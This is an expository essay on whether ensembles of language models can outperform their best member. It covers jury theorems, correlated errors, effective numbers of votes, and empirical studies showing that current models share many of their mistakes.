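# Can ensembles of diverse AI models aggregate knowledge that no single model holds?

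## What it means for a group to know more than its members

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. After training on enormous amounts of text, these models can answer questions, write software and forecast events. Many organisations now build them, so a user who doubts one model's answer can put the same question to several. An *ensemble* combines the outputs of several models, or several samples from one model, into a single answer. The survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) sorts ensemble methods by when they combine models. Some pick a suitable model before any has answered, some merge predictions piece by piece while the models write, and some work on finished answers.

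Majority voting, the simplest way to combine finished answers, returns the answer that most members gave. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes the usual set-up for a debate, in which each model first answers alone, then reads the other models' answers and reasoning and revises its own over several rounds. Prediction markets are older and were made for people. Traders buy and sell an asset that pays out if some event happens, and observers read its price as the group's probability for the event.

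All of these methods turn many opinions into one. The combined opinion might correctly answer a question that no member could have answered alone, or it might only repeat what every member absorbed from similar training text. The outcome depends first on what evidence the members collectively hold.

### Two coins and one coin

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, describe a group by its evidence. In their model, two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, want to estimate a quantity $Y$ between 0 and 1. A *signal* is one reasoner's private evidence about $Y$. The *information structure* consists of the possible states of the world, their prior probabilities, who observes which signal, and the quantity $Y$. The *pooled answer* is the expected value of $Y$ given both signals, which is what an ideal reasoner would answer after seeing everything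 Alice and Bob saw. If neither signal has anything to do with $Y$, the pooled answer is just the prior expected value of $Y$. The pooled answer can still be wrong about the world, but nobody can expect to do better with the group's evidence.

Two fair coins give the smallest example of knowledge that no single member of a group holds. Alice sees only the first coin, Bob sees only the second, and each must estimate the probability that the coins differ. Computer scientists call the function that tests whether two such inputs differ XOR, for "exclusive or". If Alice sees heads, Bob's coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, so she answers 50%. She would give the same answer if she saw tails, and Bob is in the same position.

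| Alice's coin | Bob's coin | Do they differ? | Alice's answer | Bob's answer | Pooled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | no | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| heads | tails | yes | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| tails | heads | yes | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| tails | tails | no | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Alice and Bob both answer 50% every time, so each is always off by one half, a squared error of 1/4. An answer based on both coins has an error of 0. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) calculates that, measured by the reduction in squared error, either coin alone is worth 0 and the two together are worth 1/4. No average, vote or weighting of the two answers helps, because both answers are 50% in all four rows. If Alice had said "heads" instead of stating her probability, Bob would have known the answer.

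The same effect can occur with three reasoners. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a study of how to compare groups of models fairly with single models, gives an example in which each reasoner sees one coin and the group must in effect say whether the number of heads is odd. Any two reasoners who pool what they see still have only a 50% chance of being right, but all three together can be certain. Someone who tested the reasoners only individually or in pairs would conclude that the group knew nothing about the answer.

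Now let Alice and Bob see the same coin, and ask them whether it shows heads. Each is certain alone, and hearing from the other adds nothing. Signals like these are *substitutes*: each is worth less to a reasoner who already has the other. The two separate coins in the XOR case are *complements*: each is worth more to a reasoner who already has the other. (The formal definition, which turns on diminishing returns, matters for theorems about agreement.)

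Most real evidence falls between these extremes, and it is often hard to tell where. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) imagines a disease that 0.1% of people have and a test that comes up positive ten times as often in people with the disease. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. A second positive result, from a test whose errors are independent of the first, would raise it to about 9%. But if the second test tends to fail when the first does, the correct probability is lower, and for an exact duplicate it stays at 1%. A patient who treats such tests as independent will be overconfident. Two tests for different sub-types of the disease might instead be complements. Neyman points out that without data on how the tests relate, the patient cannot calculate the correct probability. Anyone who combines the answers of several language models has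 the same problem.

### Three ways to beat the best member

An ensemble is worth using only if it is more accurate on the task than its single best model. It can achieve this in three different ways.

**Random errors cancel.** If three models each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly and their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of questions and exactly two are right on another 38.4%, so a majority vote is right on 89.6%. Condorcet's jury theorem extends this to larger groups. The gain disappears if the models always fail on the same questions, because the vote is then right on only 80%. Whenever the vote is right, at least two models gave the right answer, so voting never finds an answer that none of them had.

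**A group can outperform each of its members by choosing the right model for each question.** Suppose an exam is half law and half chemistry. One model scores 90% on law and 60% on chemistry, and another scores the reverse, so each gets 75% overall. A router that sends every question to the stronger model for that subject gets 90%. This requires information about which model is better at each subject, which a majority vote doesn't use. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper interprets this to mean that the collective "knows" the answer and that no unsupervised rule for combining the answers recovers it. However, the failure of a majority vote doesn't show that every such rule fails. Also, on a test with four options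 per question, at least one of 15 models guessing independently at random would be right about 98.7% of the time, so a right answer from one of the models can be luck rather than knowledge that a router could use.

**Someone puts pieces together.** Suppose one model has the information that a carmaker buys all its brake sensors from a single factory, and another has the information that the factory burned down last week. Together, these facts show that the carmaker is about to run short, but neither is enough alone. The two-coin case works the same way. Current models are poor at combining facts like this, at least when they communicate freely. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) reports results from HiddenBench, a benchmark that splits the relevant facts among the members of a group. Across 15 models, groups that collectively had all the facts reached 30.1% accuracy, while a single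 model given all of them reached 80.7%.

These gains have different ceilings. Neither a vote nor a chooser can return an answer that nobody gave, so both fail on every question that all the members get wrong. The share of such questions, the *all-wrong rate*, limits them however clever the rule. Putting pieces together escapes that limit. (So, in a weaker way, does averaging numbers: estimates of 90 and 110 average to 100, which neither member said.)

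### Evidence and computation

Information theory also limits what any ensemble can do. The *mutual information* between an answer $Y$ and some evidence measures how much the evidence reduces uncertainty about $Y$, in bits. In the XOR case, Alice's coin alone provides zero bits of information about the answer, and the two coins together provide one. Processing evidence cannot increase its mutual information with the answer, a result called the *data-processing inequality*. If $M$ is any message computed from evidence $C$, with or without randomness, then $I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C)$.

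*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) shows that the best rule for answering from $C$ is at least as accurate as the best rule for answering from the messages $M$. For any rule that turns $M$ into answers, a reasoner who holds $C$ could generate the same messages privately, apply that rule, and be right exactly as often.

For an ensemble, $C$ is everything that the members and the aggregator hold between them. The inequality allows a group to beat its best member. Alice and Bob can go from 50% to certainty because their joint evidence sets the limit. The inequality is restrictive when the members' evidence is redundant. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if the members' private evidence adds nothing about the answer beyond the context they all share, then no conversation among them adds anything either, whatever the protocol and however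 many rounds they talk. An ideal reader of the whole transcript would do no better than an ideal reader of the shared context alone. This holds for a closed group, but a search engine or a test suite can bring in new evidence from outside.

A language model's evidence includes both its prompt and its weights, the numbers in which training leaves traces of the text the model has seen. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the case where every model receives the same prompt as an example of redundancy. That fits several copies of one model well, but models from different companies have different weights, so their evidence may differ too. If only one company had licensed a certain archive, a fact from that archive would be a private signal even under an identical prompt. So for questions about the world, whether the members' evidence is redundant depends largely on how much their training overlapped.

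The data-processing inequality applies to an ideal reasoner who sees every consequence of the evidence at once, which no real reasoner does. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of an intercepted message in code. In Shannon's theory, the coded message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decode it. But it is nearly useless to anyone with a normal computer until somebody decrypts it. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a class of predictors that the reasoner can run. Evidence is informative to the extent that it improves the best prediction available within that class. On this measure, decryption creates usable information, so the data-processing inequality fails. If the class includes every possible predictor, the measure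 is the same as Shannon's and the inequality holds.

Mathematics is the clearest example of gaining knowledge through computation alone. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites mathematicians, who derive new knowledge from axioms without outside information, and AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level by playing only against itself. Many practical problems are limited by both evidence and computation. According to Neyman, weather forecasts suffer from sparse observations (the United States has fewer than 200 Doppler radar towers) and from the amount of computation needed to simulate the atmosphere.

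An ensemble can therefore gain without any new evidence. If several models are asked to factor 8,051, they all have the answer already in the information-theoretic sense. But if one of them finds 83 × 97 and shares it, the others can quickly check it and then use an answer they could not use before. A single model with more time might have found it too, which is why Sajjadi Mohammadabadi treats communication as just one way to use computation and leaves it to experiment whether debate beats a vote over samples with the same amount of computation. Tran and Kiela add that when a model uses a long or noisy text badly, several models that each filter or check a part of it may recover more than one model does in a single pass, though no more than an ideal reader would.

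### The echo argument

The case against ensembles of language models builds on these limits. *RAL2M* (2026), a paper on automated customer service, argues that models trained on overlapping internet text depend on one another in complicated ways, and that voting among them often improves only marginally on the strongest one.

1. Different models learn from largely the same data.
2. So they hold nearly the same evidence, and they err together.
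3. An aggregator sees only the models' outputs, and processing those outputs cannot add evidence.
4. So the aggregator gains little over the single best model.

There is some evidence that language models' training data overlaps. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) describes Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, as arguably foundational to language models. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) notes that Common Crawl makes up 85.3% of Dolma, a training corpus published in full. The companies behind the leading models usually keep their detailed data mix private, so for those models the overlap is an inference.

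Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third for random choice. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) concludes from the forecasts of three companies' models that the models behave as "a single oracle with noise". The possible causes Spiro considers include overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture, but the study does not separate their effects. Models could in principle hold different evidence and still misuse it in the same way.

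Measurements of how often and why models fail together help test the step from common data to common error. The mathematics of voting and averaging then determines how much a given amount of shared error reduces the group's accuracy, and the questions that every model misses limit what even a perfect method of choosing among their answers could add. Theorems on agreement and on markets address part of the third premise by establishing when an aggregator that sees only probabilities or prices learns everything the members know, and when it is stuck at 50%, as with the two coins. Some experiments deliberately make the second premise false by giving each model a piece of the answer that the others don't see, to test whether models can pool different evidence. Debates among models that face the same question test whether discussion adds useful computation, a possibility the argument leaves out.

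## Voting and the independence of errors

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, proved the first theorem about the accuracy of majority votes. It concerns a group voting on a question that has two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the theorem in modern form, with two premises:

- **Competence.** Every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ is above one half.
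- **Independence.** Whatever the true answer is, one voter's being right does not change the probability that another is right.

If both hold, the majority of an odd-sized group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1.

The limit follows from the law of large numbers. With many independent voters, the share who are right settles near $p$, and since $p$ is above one half, the majority is right. To see why each step up in size helps, take a group of $2m+1$ voters and add two more. The newcomers can change the result only if the margin was a single vote and both of them side with the minority. They might rescue a wrong verdict or spoil a right one, and the net change in the majority's accuracy is

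$$\binom{2m+1}{m}\,p^{m+1}(1-p)^{m+1}(2p-1).$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below.

Suppose each voter is right 68% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is then right 75.8% of the time, a majority of nine 87.5%, and a majority of 25 about 97%. If each voter is right only 32% of the time, a majority of nine is right 12.5% of the time.

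The requirement that all voters be equally good also matters. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, all independently, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, show that the best rule for independent voters weights each vote by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Here that gives the strong voter a weight of 2.20 and each weak voter 0.41, so the two weak voters can never outvote the strong one, and the group does no better than its best member.

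### What a correlated vote is worth

A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared method, correlate the votes of people who have never met. Likewise, two language models that don't communicate can still repeat a mistake from the same web page.

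The cost of this correlation is easy to calculate. Let $X_i$ be 1 if voter $i$ is right and 0 otherwise, so that each $X_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$. Let $\rho$ be the average correlation over all pairs of voters. (This is the same number as their average error correlation, since a voter's error is just $1-X_i$.) The variance of the total number of correct votes has $N$ terms for the individual voters and $N(N-1)$ terms for the ordered pairs:

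$$N\,p(1-p)+N(N-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p).$$

Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}{N}.$$

For $M$ independent voters the variance would be $p(1-p)/M$. The two are equal when $M$ is the *effective number of votes*,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

If $\rho$ is positive, this can never exceed $1/\rho$, however many voters join.

| Voters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
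|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.50 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.00 | 2.65 | 1.80 | 1.22 |
| 25 | 25 | 7.35 | 3.05 | 1.92 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.17 | 3.26 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| Limit | none | 10 | 3.33 | 2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from three voters to a hundred adds about half a vote.

The formula comes from survey statistics. Interviewing fifty neighbours is cheaper than interviewing fifty people scattered across a country, but neighbours resemble each other. Statisticians call the factor by which this inflates the variance the "design effect". According to the UN Statistics Division, Kish coined the term in 1965. *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish, Groves and Krotki, 1975) works through a case in which fifty people per cluster and a correlation of 0.10 give a design effect of 5.9, so the fifty interviews are worth between eight and nine independent ones.

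Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, applied the idea to sources that give numerical estimates with correlated errors. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on its precision tend to be "remarkably low". Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, likewise showed that $m$ dependent experts are worth $k$ independent ones, with $k$ no greater than $m$. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) reports the same pattern in real forecasts, where averaging the predictions of more professional forecasters improves accuracy with sharply diminishing gains. It attributes the diminishing gains to the average dependence between the forecasters' errors.

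### When all voters see the same evidence

The effective number of votes measures how precise the vote is, but not what the vote converges on. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows what the vote converges on when a jury hears one body of evidence in court.

In Condorcet's model, each juror has a separate clue about whether the defendant is guilty. In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the votes only through a body of evidence that the jurors share. An ideal interpreter would reach a particular verdict from that evidence. Each juror reaches the same verdict with a probability above one half, and jurors misinterpret the evidence independently of one another. By the law of large numbers, the probability that the majority matches the ideal interpreter's verdict therefore approaches one as the jury grows. But even the ideal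 interpreter can be wrong if the evidence is misleading. The working paper, Dietrich and List (2002), gives the example of wind blowing an innocent person's hair onto the scene of a crime. The majority's accuracy therefore converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

Suppose the evidence points to the correct answer in 80% of trials, and each juror interprets it correctly 80% of the time. A juror can be right by interpreting accurate evidence correctly or misleading evidence incorrectly, so each juror's accuracy is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68\%$. The voters in the earlier example have the same accuracy, which makes the two juries easy to compare.

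| Jurors | Separate evidence | Same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 75.8% | 73.8% |
| 9 | 87.5% | 78.8% |
| 25 | 97.0% | 80.0% |
| Limit | 100% | 80% |

The correlation between any two jurors in the right-hand column is about 0.26. Nine of these jurors reach nearly the highest accuracy that any number of them could, and only better evidence would raise that limit. The model also covers deliberation, because Dietrich and List allow the "body of evidence" to include everything the jurors say to each other before they vote. In the published version, they also prove that if the standard for "no reasonable doubt" is strict enough, even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt.

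The cap applies to an ensemble of models only as far as its members share their evidence.

### Whether a follower's belief counts

Philosophers have debated a more direct form of dependence, where one person believes something because another does. In 2001 Alvin Goldman discussed a guru whose followers accept whatever the guru believes. Goldman argued that once we know the guru's opinion, the followers' agreement adds no weight, however many there are, because they would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong.

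This argument has a simple form in probability. Let $H$ be the claim, $G$ the guru's belief in it and $F$ the follower's. The follower's agreement should change our odds on $H$ by the factor

$$\frac{P(F\mid G,H)}{P(F\mid G,\text{not }H)}.$$

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

Jennifer Lackey objected that people rarely rely on others this blindly. A person may have good reasons for trusting a colleague, may check the colleague's record, and may reject claims that look wrong. On Lackey's view, such a person's agreement can still count. Thomas Kelly, writing about disagreement, ties the weight of numbers to how independently people reached their shared view, so a crowd that reasoned from one source is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

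Much of this dispute is about degree. Suppose a doctor repeats 95% of a colleague's correct diagnoses and 70% of the incorrect ones. The doctor's agreement then multiplies the odds that a diagnosis is correct by 1.36, while an agreeing independent opinion that is right 68% of the time would multiply them by 2.13. On a logarithmic scale, where independent pieces of evidence add up, the doctor's agreement provides about two fifths as much evidence as the independent opinion. Goldman is right about the blind follower, and Lackey is right that most followers would catch some mistakes. How many they would catch is an empirical question, as it is for a language model that learned from another model's outputs.

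### The same correlation can help or hurt

Positively correlated voters can still be more accurate as a group than one voter alone. In the table above, three jurors with the same evidence were together right 73.8% of the time, against 68% for each juror alone. But the average correlation doesn't guarantee that a group will do better than a single voter.

Suppose three models all answer correctly on 52% of questions, and on the other 48% exactly one of them is right, each equally often. Every model is then right on $52+16=68\%$ of questions. The correlation between any two is again about 0.26, so the effective number of votes is the same as for the three jurors, just under two. Yet the majority is right on only 52% of questions, because on the rest two wrong votes outnumber the correct one. Accuracies and pairwise correlations therefore do not determine how good a majority vote will be, since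 it also depends on how often three or more models fail together.

Majority voting can be more accurate when models' errors are negatively correlated than when they are independent. If three models are each wrong on a different third of the questions, exactly two are right on every question, so the majority is always right. Three independent voters with the same accuracy would have a correct majority only 74.1% of the time. The correlation between any two of these models is −0.5, so the variance formula gives zero variance for the share of correct votes, which is two thirds on every question.

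Large groups of voters cannot have much negative correlation. A variance can't be negative, so the average correlation among $N$ voters can't fall below $-1/(N-1)$, which is about −0.04 for 25 voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls negative correlation rare but interesting, and models that learned from similar text seem unlikely to have it unless someone designs them to.

### Independent given what?

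Errors can also look correlated simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose nine models answer a test of yes/no questions. Half the questions are easy, and each model gets 95% of them right. The other half are trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, and each model gets 41% right. Within each half, the models' errors are independent. Across the whole test, each model is right 68% of the time and the error correlation is about 0.34, because a question that one model gets wrong is probably a trick question.

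Whether these models are independent depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold the type of question fixed, they are, but then the competence premise fails on the trick questions, where each model is more often wrong than right. Over the whole test, the competence premise holds but independence fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between the two premises, because making independence plausible requires holding fixed all the common causes of the votes, and some of those causes will almost inevitably be misleading.

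Here the majority vote of nine models is right on nearly all the easy questions but on only 28.8% of the trick questions, or 64.4% overall, which is lower than the 68% one model gets alone. With more models, overall accuracy falls towards 50%. If the models instead got 85% of the easy questions and 51% of the trick questions right, their average would still be 68%, but the majority's accuracy would approach 100% as the group grew. In the limit, the majority's accuracy depends on how many questions leave a typical voter more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and List's misleading evidence is a special case of this.

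Turkmen and colleagues express the loss in terms of information. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $X_S$ the models' answers and $D$ the difficulty of the question. If difficulty is unrelated to the correct answer, then

$$I(Y;X_S)=I(Y;X_S\mid D)-I(Y;D\mid X_S).$$

The first term on the right is how much someone who knew the difficulty could learn from the votes. The term subtracted from it, which they call the price of difficulty, is how much of that is lost by not knowing the difficulty. In the example, someone who could recognise the trick questions would reverse the majority's answer on them and be right on 85.6% of the test. Someone who knew only the overall figures should follow the majority when at least eight models agree and the minority otherwise, and would be right on 79.1%. A plain majority vote is right on 64.4%.

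### A floor on the error of model ensembles

Real questions don't come in two neat types, so Turkmen and colleagues use a continuous scale of difficulty. In their model, called a Gaussian copula, each question gives each model $j$ a hidden score

$$Z_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j,$$

where $U$ is a factor common to all the models and $\xi_j$ belongs to model $j$ alone. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold, which they set so that each model has accuracy $\alpha$.

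Once $U$ is fixed, the models' errors are independent, so in a very large ensemble the share of models that err settles at a value that depends only on $U$. The majority is wrong whenever $U$ is low enough to push that share above one half. The probability of this gives the error of an infinitely large ensemble,

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For models that are each 80% accurate, the floor is 6.2% when $\rho$ is 0.3, 12.8% when it is 0.55, and 18.8% when it is 0.9. At $\rho=1$ the floor is 20%, the error of a single model, and as $\rho$ approaches zero the floor disappears and Condorcet's conclusion returns.

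The $\rho$ in this formula is the correlation between hidden scores, which is larger than the correlation between actual errors. For models that are 80% accurate, a hidden correlation of 0.55 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.33. Using 0.55 in the formula for effective votes would give the ensemble a maximum of 1.8 effective votes, when the correct maximum is about 3.

No rule that uses only the votes can beat this floor. In this statistical model, a majority vote is the best such rule because any given split is more likely to come from a question that most models get right, which was not true of the trick questions above. The theorem also assumes equal accuracies and one common factor, and it doesn't apply to someone who reads the models' reasoning or tests their answers.

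The statistical model does fit some real data. Turkmen and colleagues gave 12 language models true/false versions of medical exam questions and found hidden correlations averaging 0.55. When they simulated errors from the fitted statistical model, the number of language models failing together on a question closely matched the number they had observed.

If correlation sets the floor, it should also affect which models belong in an ensemble. When errors are independent, Turkmen and colleagues prove that the best panel of $k$ models is simply the $k$ most accurate. When errors are correlated it may not be, but avoiding correlation at all costs is wrong too. If the models' errors $E$ are unrelated to whether the correct answer is yes or no, the information that model $j$ adds to a panel $S$ is

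$$I(Y;X_j)-I(X_j;X_S)+I(E_j;E_S).$$

The formula gives a better result when the panel's answers are accurate and a worse one when they repeat each other. But its last term has a plus sign, so dependence between errors can be useful.

A model that does no better than chance can still improve an ensemble, even if its errors are positively correlated with another model's. Suppose model A is right on 80% of yes/no questions, and model B is right on only 50% and is wrong every time A is wrong. Whenever the two disagree, which happens on 30% of questions, A must be right. Now add model C, which is right 80% of the time independently of both. With only A and C, we can't do better than 80%, because we have no way to settle their disagreements. With B, we can use A's answer when A and B disagree and C's answer when they agree, and be right on $30+0.8\times70=86\%$ of questions. B complements the other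 models, much like the second coin in the two-coin example, though a plain majority vote would lose this benefit.

In practice the gains were small. On the medical questions, a panel of five models chosen for the information they added had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models and 16.9% for the single best model. Using all 12 models made the results worse, because Turkmen and colleagues had to learn what each pattern of votes implied from only about 6,700 examples, and 12 yes/no votes can form 4,096 patterns.

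## How far current models err together, and why

The value of a vote among models depends on how correlated their errors are. Researchers can't derive that correlation from theory, so they have to give many models the same questions and compare their mistakes. They have used several measures, and a high value on one can mean something quite different from a high value on another.

### Measuring shared error

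The simplest measure is the error correlation used in the formula for effective votes. It ignores what the wrong answers were, so two models that miss exactly the same questions have a correlation of 1 even if they never give the same wrong answer. Unequal error rates keep the correlation below 1. If one model is wrong on 10% of questions and another on 5%, their correlation can't exceed 0.69, even if the first model misses everything the second does.

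Kim and colleagues instead measured how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, which does not capture how often both are wrong. The rate expected by chance also depends on the number of answer options. It is one third with four options, one ninth with ten, and 100% on yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct agreement for accuracy. Two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, while two with 50% accuracy will match on only 50%. The correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the agreement observed, and divides by the largest value that difference could take:

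$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Their version, CAPA, compares the answers themselves and accounts for confidence. If two models give option $o$ the probabilities $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average over all questions of $\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$. The chance level $c_{\text{exp}}$ comes from two imaginary unrelated models with the same average accuracies as the real pair, which spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

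To see how far the three measures can differ, suppose three pairs of models take a test of 100 four-option questions. Every model gets 80 right and always assigns 100% probability to the answer it picks.

| Pair | Questions both miss | Same wrong answer | Error correlation | Agreement when both wrong | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.42 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0.00 | 100% | 0.08 |
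| C | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.37 |

Pair A is the most alike on the first measure and the least alike on the second.

CAPA's own weakness is that it falls when models are unsure. Suppose two identical models answer yes/no questions correctly 60% of the time and always give their chosen answer a probability of 70%. They agree on everything, yet their CAPA is only 0.15. It would be 1 if they were always certain. Models can therefore seem more alike when they have only become more confident.

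For numerical answers, researchers correlate the size and direction of the errors. Spiro did this for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions about events, and found an average correlation of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training gave 0.78. Even unrelated forecasts can produce a correlation this high, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. For example, if events happen half the time and two forecasters pick unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.25, their errors will correlate at 0.8. Better evidence of a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

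### A panel of nine judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. 100 people had already answered the same question for each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

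The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By the formula for effective votes, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. The difference was two items in 1,000, fewer than the 11 on which the vote was tied. However, nobody could have identified Qwen3-32B as the best model without the answer key.

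Kohli also simulated nine models that make the same kinds of errors as the real ones, but independently. Their vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine real models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent models would have produced less than one such item. The real models all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%).

The result held on two other sets of sentences and on a task where the models chose the better of two responses. The panel was worth 2.0 to 2.5 votes each time, and the single best model beat it by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

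People seemed more independent than the models. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and found them worth 5.8 votes on the main dataset, and 4.0 and 4.8 on the two other sets of sentences. But this comparison favours people, because the right answer was whatever most of the same people chose. If most of them misread a sentence, a model that read it correctly counted as wrong. Some of the models' errors were also debatable. Of the 51 items that every model missed, 36 were among the third of items on which people disagreed most.

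### Leaderboards, estimates and metaphors

Kim and colleagues covered far more models. They included 71 from the leaderboard where two wrong models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and 349 from a second, where the models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. On the second leaderboard, two wrong models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance, and every pair agreed more often than expected by chance. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models' ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

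More accurate models agreed more on their errors. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, give the same wrong answer on 74% of the questions they both miss. For two models each one standard deviation below average, the figure is 52%.

Goel and colleagues found the same pattern in 130 models on two hard benchmarks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose steadily with accuracy. The models' growing confidence could explain some of this rise, but it can't explain Kim and colleagues' result, because their measure doesn't use probabilities.

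Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open models 529 Fermi problems, which are questions about quantities that people can only estimate. They collected about 350 answers from each model to each question and measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1. Averaging a model's answers to a question removes random variation and leaves the error the model makes on that question every time. The average correlation of these errors between pairs of models was 0.83.

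That figure depends on a few extreme questions. The true answers range from $10^{-29}$ to $10^{90}$, and a few enormous errors can dominate a correlation. When Fortuna and Bertalanič ranked the errors, capped them or dropped the extreme questions, the correlation was still high, at 0.64 to 0.67. Single answers from different models correlated at 0.59, so thirty of them would be equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones.

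All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This pattern needn't reflect anything they learned in common, because any estimator that leans towards typical values when unsure will produce it. It also explains little of the correlation, which was still between 0.60 and 0.69 after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the trend.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied requests with no right answer, such as asking for a metaphor about time. They collected responses from more than 70 models and turned each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. On a scale where 1 means identical, responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

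However, Jiang and colleagues used a weak baseline, comparing these figures with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is bound to be low. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often. So there is still some convergence, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues did find heavy concentration on one idea, with 80.5% of the 750 metaphors they collected comparing time to a river.

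Neither study had people write their own answers for comparison. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that did, and it found models' creative responses much more alike than people's. But giving the same creative response, such as comparing time to a river, isn't an error. These studies show that models have similar habits, but evidence that they share mistakes has to come from questions with correct answers.

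### Shared text and the random-string test

According to the echo argument, models err together because they were trained on the same text. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on separate text and compare their errors, but none of these studies did that. Spiro found some indirect evidence: on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters and models had similar biases across five topics, as we'd expect if models had absorbed human habits from text. But five topics are very few, and the resemblance disappeared on later questions.

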